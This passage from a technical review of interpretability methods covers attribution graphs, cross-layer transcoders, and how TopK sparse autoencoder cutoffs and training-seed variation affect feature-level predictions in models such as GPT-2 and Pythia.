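For example, a token might activate one feature, which activates a second, which promotes the output. If the two features and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error, the completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it counts only the part of the output's input that traces back through all three steps to the token.

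The replacement score depends on the length of the paths as well as the accuracy of each step. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder and a set of separate transcoders had similar completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths probably explain much of this gap. If it skips steps that the original model takes, its higher score doesn't mean that it describes the computation more accurately.

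Scores also vary by prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the features involved in refusing.

### Attribution graphs for GPT-2 small

Researchers can use the greater-than task to compare these graphs with a known mechanism. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small with 49,152 features per layer. With an L0 of 79, its predictions had a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers chose features using a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then tested those features on other starting years.

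The transcoder features were less tidy than the neurons Hanna, Liu and Variengien found. One of the most influential features promoted years after about 60 whatever the starting year, even 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and on ordinary text it fired before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Choosing features from a single prompt may have favoured narrow ones, so the differences don't necessarily come from the transcoder itself.

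*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs. The paper's GPT-2 transcoder has 24,576 features per layer and took about five hours to train on eight H100 processors. At the end of training, its average L0 was 10.0 and its explained variance was 0.75. Explained variance peaked early in training, then fell as the sparsity penalty increased.

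They report typical replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The two scores are compatible, since losing 5% at each of four steps leaves about 81%. Their example GPT-2 graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77.

The remaining 23% of the influence starts from error nodes, so the graph can't trace it back to the prompt. The score of 0.77 is a share of absolute influence, which can differ from the share of the output that the graph explains. Suppose two fully traced features contribute 4 and −3 to the output, and an error contributes 2. The features account for 7 of the 9 units of absolute influence, so the score is about 0.78, but the error supplies 2 of the total output of 3.

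Because the attention patterns are frozen, even a graph with a score of 1 would not show why the model attended to a particular word. Pruning lowers the score if the removed nodes count as errors, so the full graph's score can overstate how much readers learn from the pruned graph they see.

When Draye and colleagues trained transcoders to maximise the score directly, training was unstable and the results were noisy, so they continued to minimise reconstruction error.

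### Approximating a computation or an activation

A transcoder's error is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction of it. Ge and colleagues trained both transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, and their results show why the usual measures are hard to compare. The table gives the range across layers when one transcoder or SAE is spliced in.

| | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Loss (nats) |
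|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders for the MLPs | 73–94% | 77–99.7% | 3.18–3.22 |
| SAEs for the residual stream | 85–99% | 98–99.9% | 3.19–3.39 |

The model's loss was generally lower with the transcoders, even though they scored worse on the first two measures. A transcoder replaces only what one MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas a residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything in it. Loss recovered makes the transcoders look worse than they are because removing one MLP raises the loss only slightly.

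Transcoders can mispredict how an MLP responds to a change. With an SAE and its error node, a change to a feature passes through the model's real MLPs, whereas in a local replacement model it passes through the transcoder while the error stays constant. Suppose an MLP computes x² and a transcoder approximates it with ReLU(x). At x = 2, the true output is 4 and the transcoder gives 2, so the error node supplies the other 2. If an intervention reduces x to 1, the true output falls to 1, but the local replacement model gives 1 + 2 = 3.

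A sparse replacement can have a small error on ordinary text and still differ from the original MLP layer on other inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar in the next layer but diverged in later ones.

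## How a TopK cutoff makes attribution graphs miss feature changes

An attribution graph uses gradients to predict how an intervention on one feature will change later ones. This works poorly if the later features come from a TopK SAE, because they can switch on or off abruptly. Suppose k is 2 and features A, B and C have scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The SAE keeps the top two, A and B. An intervention at an earlier layer then shifts B's score to 1.9 and C's to 2.0. B's strength drops from 2.0 to 0 and C's jumps from 0 to 2.0, but the usual graph predicts only that B will weaken by 0.1.

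Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in SAEs for Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-160M. Li also tested a correction, which predicted the features much better but the model's output worse.

### The margin and the two predictions

Li studied pairs of residual-stream SAEs at consecutive layers. Li intervened by multiplying the strength f of one active feature in the earlier SAE by a factor α, where α = 0 removes the feature. If the feature's direction is d, this changes the activation by (α − 1)fd.

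Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one at the same position, and let eⱼ be the encoder weights of feature j in the later SAE. To first order, that feature's score pⱼ changes by

Δpⱼ ≈ (α − 1)f × (eⱼ · Jd)

where eⱼ · Jd is the weight of the graph's edge between the two features.

A feature's margin is the distance its score has to move, with all other scores fixed, before the SAE switches it on or off:

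- **active feature:** its score minus the highest inactive score
- **inactive feature:** its score minus the lowest active score

If the score to subtract is negative, zero replaces it, because a TopK SAE never keeps a negative score. In the example, A has a margin of 3.1, B of 0.1 and C of −0.1. If B's score falls and C's rises by just over 0.05 each, they swap places.

Li compared two ways of turning the predicted scores into feature strengths:

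- **Keep the original selection:** add Δp to the strengths of the features that were already active, and leave the rest at zero. This is the usual method.
- **Select again:** add Δp to every feature's score, including inactive ones, then keep the k highest positive scores.

Reapplying the TopK selection gives the right answer in the example. Li proves that this method is exact whenever the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention. Attention blocks and MLPs don't respond linearly, so some error remains.

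### How often the active features change

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on 512 positions in ordinary text. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer's SAE in 74–89% of cases. Even weakening a feature by 10% did so in 19–25% of cases.

When removing a feature changed which features the TopK cutoff kept, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in feature strengths. The strengths of these switching features typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their scores did.

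The table gives the median error of each prediction after removing one feature. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. In the example with A, B and C, the usual graph scores about 0.98.

| SAE pair | Original selection | Selected again |
|---|---|---|
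| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

(The deduplicated model's training data contained fewer repeated documents.)

In the last row, the only pair of ReLU SAEs, removing a feature still switched some later feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the switched features accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU feature's strength rises gradually from zero, so a small change in its score can't produce a large jump.

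Tracking the scores of inactive features is not enough to get the improvement, because an intervention can also move the cutoff. If an intervention raised the scores of A, B and C by 0.2 each, C would pass the old cutoff of 2.0, but A and B would still be the top two. Li tried comparing every predicted score with the cutoff from before the intervention. On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, pooled over three intervention sizes, this gave a median error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for selecting the top K features again.

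Predicting which features will switch on also requires both the margin and the change in score. On the same pair, Li ranked the inactive features in three ways and, from the top of each ranking, took as many features as had switched on. Ranking by predicted score found 85% of the features that switched on, compared with 43% for margin alone and 3% for predicted increase alone.

Selecting again loses its advantage for large interventions. When Li removed all 16 active features at once on this pair, selecting again had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the usual method's 0.631. Combining it with integrated gradients, which average the derivative along the intervention, reduced the error to 0.124.

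Predicting the strengths was also slower than calculating them exactly. For 48 interventions at one position on a data-centre GPU, predicting them by selecting again took 10.3 milliseconds, while calculating them by rerunning the relevant part of the model took 2.9 milliseconds. Li therefore recommends calculating them exactly when a researcher needs only the strengths.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

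Li next tested whether more accurate feature strengths would better predict the effect on the model's output. Li gave Pythia-70M subject-verb agreement prompts, such as "The teacher near the cars", and measured the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verbs.

For each intervention on a layer-3 feature, Li predicted the new strengths of the layer-4 features, wrote them into the model and ran the remaining layers. Li kept the reconstruction error at layer 4 at its original value. The table compares the resulting change in logit difference with the true change.

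| Layer-4 feature strengths | Average error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Predicted with the original selection | 0.146 |
| Left unchanged | 0.237 |
| Recomputed exactly | 0.269 |
| Predicted by selecting again | 0.285 |

Even using the exact feature strengths gave worse results than leaving the features unchanged, so inaccurate feature predictions can't be the main problem. The problem is that the test leaves out the change in reconstruction error.

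The example shows why this matters. Suppose A, B and C have perpendicular directions and each score is the activation's component along that direction.

| | Activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (5.0, 2.0, 1.9) | (5.0, 2.0, 0) | (0, 0, 1.9) |
| After | (5.0, 1.9, 2.0) | (5.0, 0, 2.0) | (0, 1.9, 0) |

The activation barely changes, but the reconstruction changes a lot, and the error changes almost as much in the opposite direction. Adding the old error to the new reconstruction gives (5.0, 0, 3.9), which nearly doubles C and leaves out B. Adding the old error to the usual graph's prediction instead gives (5.0, 1.9, 1.9), which is much closer to the true activation even though the graph has the wrong features.

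The same thing happens in real TopK SAEs. When the selection changed, the features that switched on or off typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times the length of the entire change in the activation. The change in the error cancelled the excess. On the ReLU pair, the ratio was only 0.045.

A TopK feature that switches on after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation has changed much. The information may already have been in the activation, just below the SAE's cutoff. Repeating the TopK selection after the intervention predicts which features the SAE will use, but doesn't by itself predict how the model will behave.

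Changing an earlier feature also changes the later errors, which limits what error nodes can do. The local replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues could have a similar problem, because they hold these errors constant and their JumpReLU features also jump at a threshold. Li did not test transcoders or JumpReLU SAEs.

The output test covered one task, one pair of SAEs and interventions at the last token only. Li had also planned to test the copying of repeated sequences, but dropped it because Pythia-70M favored the right token on only 44% of the trial prompts. The results in the table exclude interventions with very small effects. Including them lowered the average errors, but selecting again still had about twice the error of the usual method (0.178 compared with 0.084).

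### Chaining predictions across layers

The changing error causes even more trouble when a prediction passes through several layers. Li changed features in layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicted the feature strengths in layer 5. One approach predicted the change in layer 4's features, converted it back into an activation change, and passed that through the next block. Another kept the predicted activation change throughout and converted it into features only at layer 5.

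| What passes through layer 4 | Median error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Feature changes, original selection | 0.884 |
| Feature changes, selected again | 0.999 |
| Feature changes, recomputed exactly | 0.996 |
| Predicted activation change | 0.053 |
| True activation change | 0.029 |

An error of 1 is no better than predicting that nothing will change, so passing on the exact feature changes was almost useless. In the example, this would pass on a change of (0, −2.0, 2.0) when the activation had changed by only (0, −0.1, 0.1). The omitted change in the reconstruction error would have cancelled most of the passed change.

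Li recommends staying in the residual stream until the last layer. The gradients in *Sparse Feature Circuits* similarly bypass the SAEs.

### How much dictionaries differ between seeds

The cutoff also affects comparisons between graphs from different SAEs. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed, so two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn different features. Their graphs will then have different nodes even when the model does the same thing.

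In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) paired the features of two SAEs one to one, using an algorithm that maximizes the total similarity between paired directions. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

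Two TopK SAEs trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Features that appeared with more seeds were more interpretable on average, but some that appeared with only one seed had clear descriptions. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a researcher would find useful.

Paulo and Belrose also compared SAE types on GPT-2 and found that features overlapped more between seeds for ReLU and gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs. They suggest that TopK's abrupt cutoff may make training more likely to settle on different solutions.

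In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail on layer 7 of GPT-2. For their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table shows some of the SAE types they compared, all with 16,384 features.

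| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At a similar L0, TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better but have far more unstable features. The ReLU SAEs' worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32, though it uses nearly three times as many features per token.

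The unstable features mattered less to the model. They fired less often than stable ones, and their automatic descriptions more often mentioned spelling or punctuation. Removing them from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency.

Unstable features from different seeds lay in similar subspaces even though their individual directions differed, so they are not just noise. A toy model suggests how this can happen. It had 80 features with generic directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs from different seeds consistently found the 80 generic features and the plane, but they learned different directions within the plane.

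More training makes an SAE's features more reproducible, but reconstruction can look good long before the features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference SAE's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

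Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found a similar delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore recommends that benchmarks report agreement between seeds and compare it with the agreement between random dictionaries.

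Training for longer may not remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in their main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. They made a more stable SAE by collecting features that reappeared across seeds and briefly training them together, with almost no loss of explained variance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead replaces the encoder with an algorithm that searches for a sparse combination separately for each activation. This gave more consistent dictionaries, but it raises Bricken and colleagues' concern that a stronger encoder might find features the model can't read.

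### Comparing graphs from different seeds

Two graphs can describe nearly the same computation even if few of their features match. To test this, Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from six seeds. Li then wrote each feature vector from one seed as a combination of a few vectors from another, and used these combinations to convert one seed's graph into the other's.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the converted graph's squared error to the squared size of the graph it should reproduce. On the whole graph, including inactive features, using combinations of features scored 0.57 and one-to-one matching scored 0.22. Matching features individually therefore makes the graphs look more different than they are.

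Li also tried to reproduce only the part of a graph that connects active features, which is the part a researcher would normally see. The score was 0.85 with all of the other seed's features available, but fell to 0.47 with only the ones active at that position.

The cutoff explains most of this drop. Suppose a feature in one SAE corresponds to the sum of two features in another, but one of those two is just below the cutoff. The second SAE's graph then leaves out part of the connection, although its dictionary could represent it. When Li added back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff, the score recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random 10%.

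These SAEs were trained on about 200 million activations, and the overlap between seeds was still increasing when training ended, so longer training might make their graphs more alike.

### What carries over to GPT-2 small

This problem should affect attribution between Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small much less, because they use ReLU. On the one ReLU pair Li tested, features that switched on or off had little effect. The evidence is limited, because Li did not test GPT-2 small, and the ReLU pair also differed from the TopK pair on the same model in its training software, amount of data and context length.

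The reconstruction error can change even when the jump is small. On the ReLU pair, the change in the reconstruction was typically 0.64 times as long as the change in the activation, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 between them. If both figures applied to the same intervention, the change in the error would be about 0.8 times as long as the change in the activation. So a researcher using Bloom's SAEs should still recompute the later errors after an intervention, or pass the full activation change from layer to layer.

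OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small are more likely to have this problem because they use TopK. Neuronpedia lists 131,072 features for one of them, four times as many as in the public TopK SAEs that Li tested. Nobody has measured how often an intervention changes which of these features are active. In Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers, 89% of interventions did, but the share could differ in GPT-2 small because it depends on how close the inactive features are to the cutoff.

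Researchers can check this by removing an earlier feature, running the model and applying the later SAE to the new activation. If the later features change much more than the activation does, the cutoff is probably responsible. Kissane and colleagues' ablations in attention layer 5 avoid this problem because no later SAE was selecting features.
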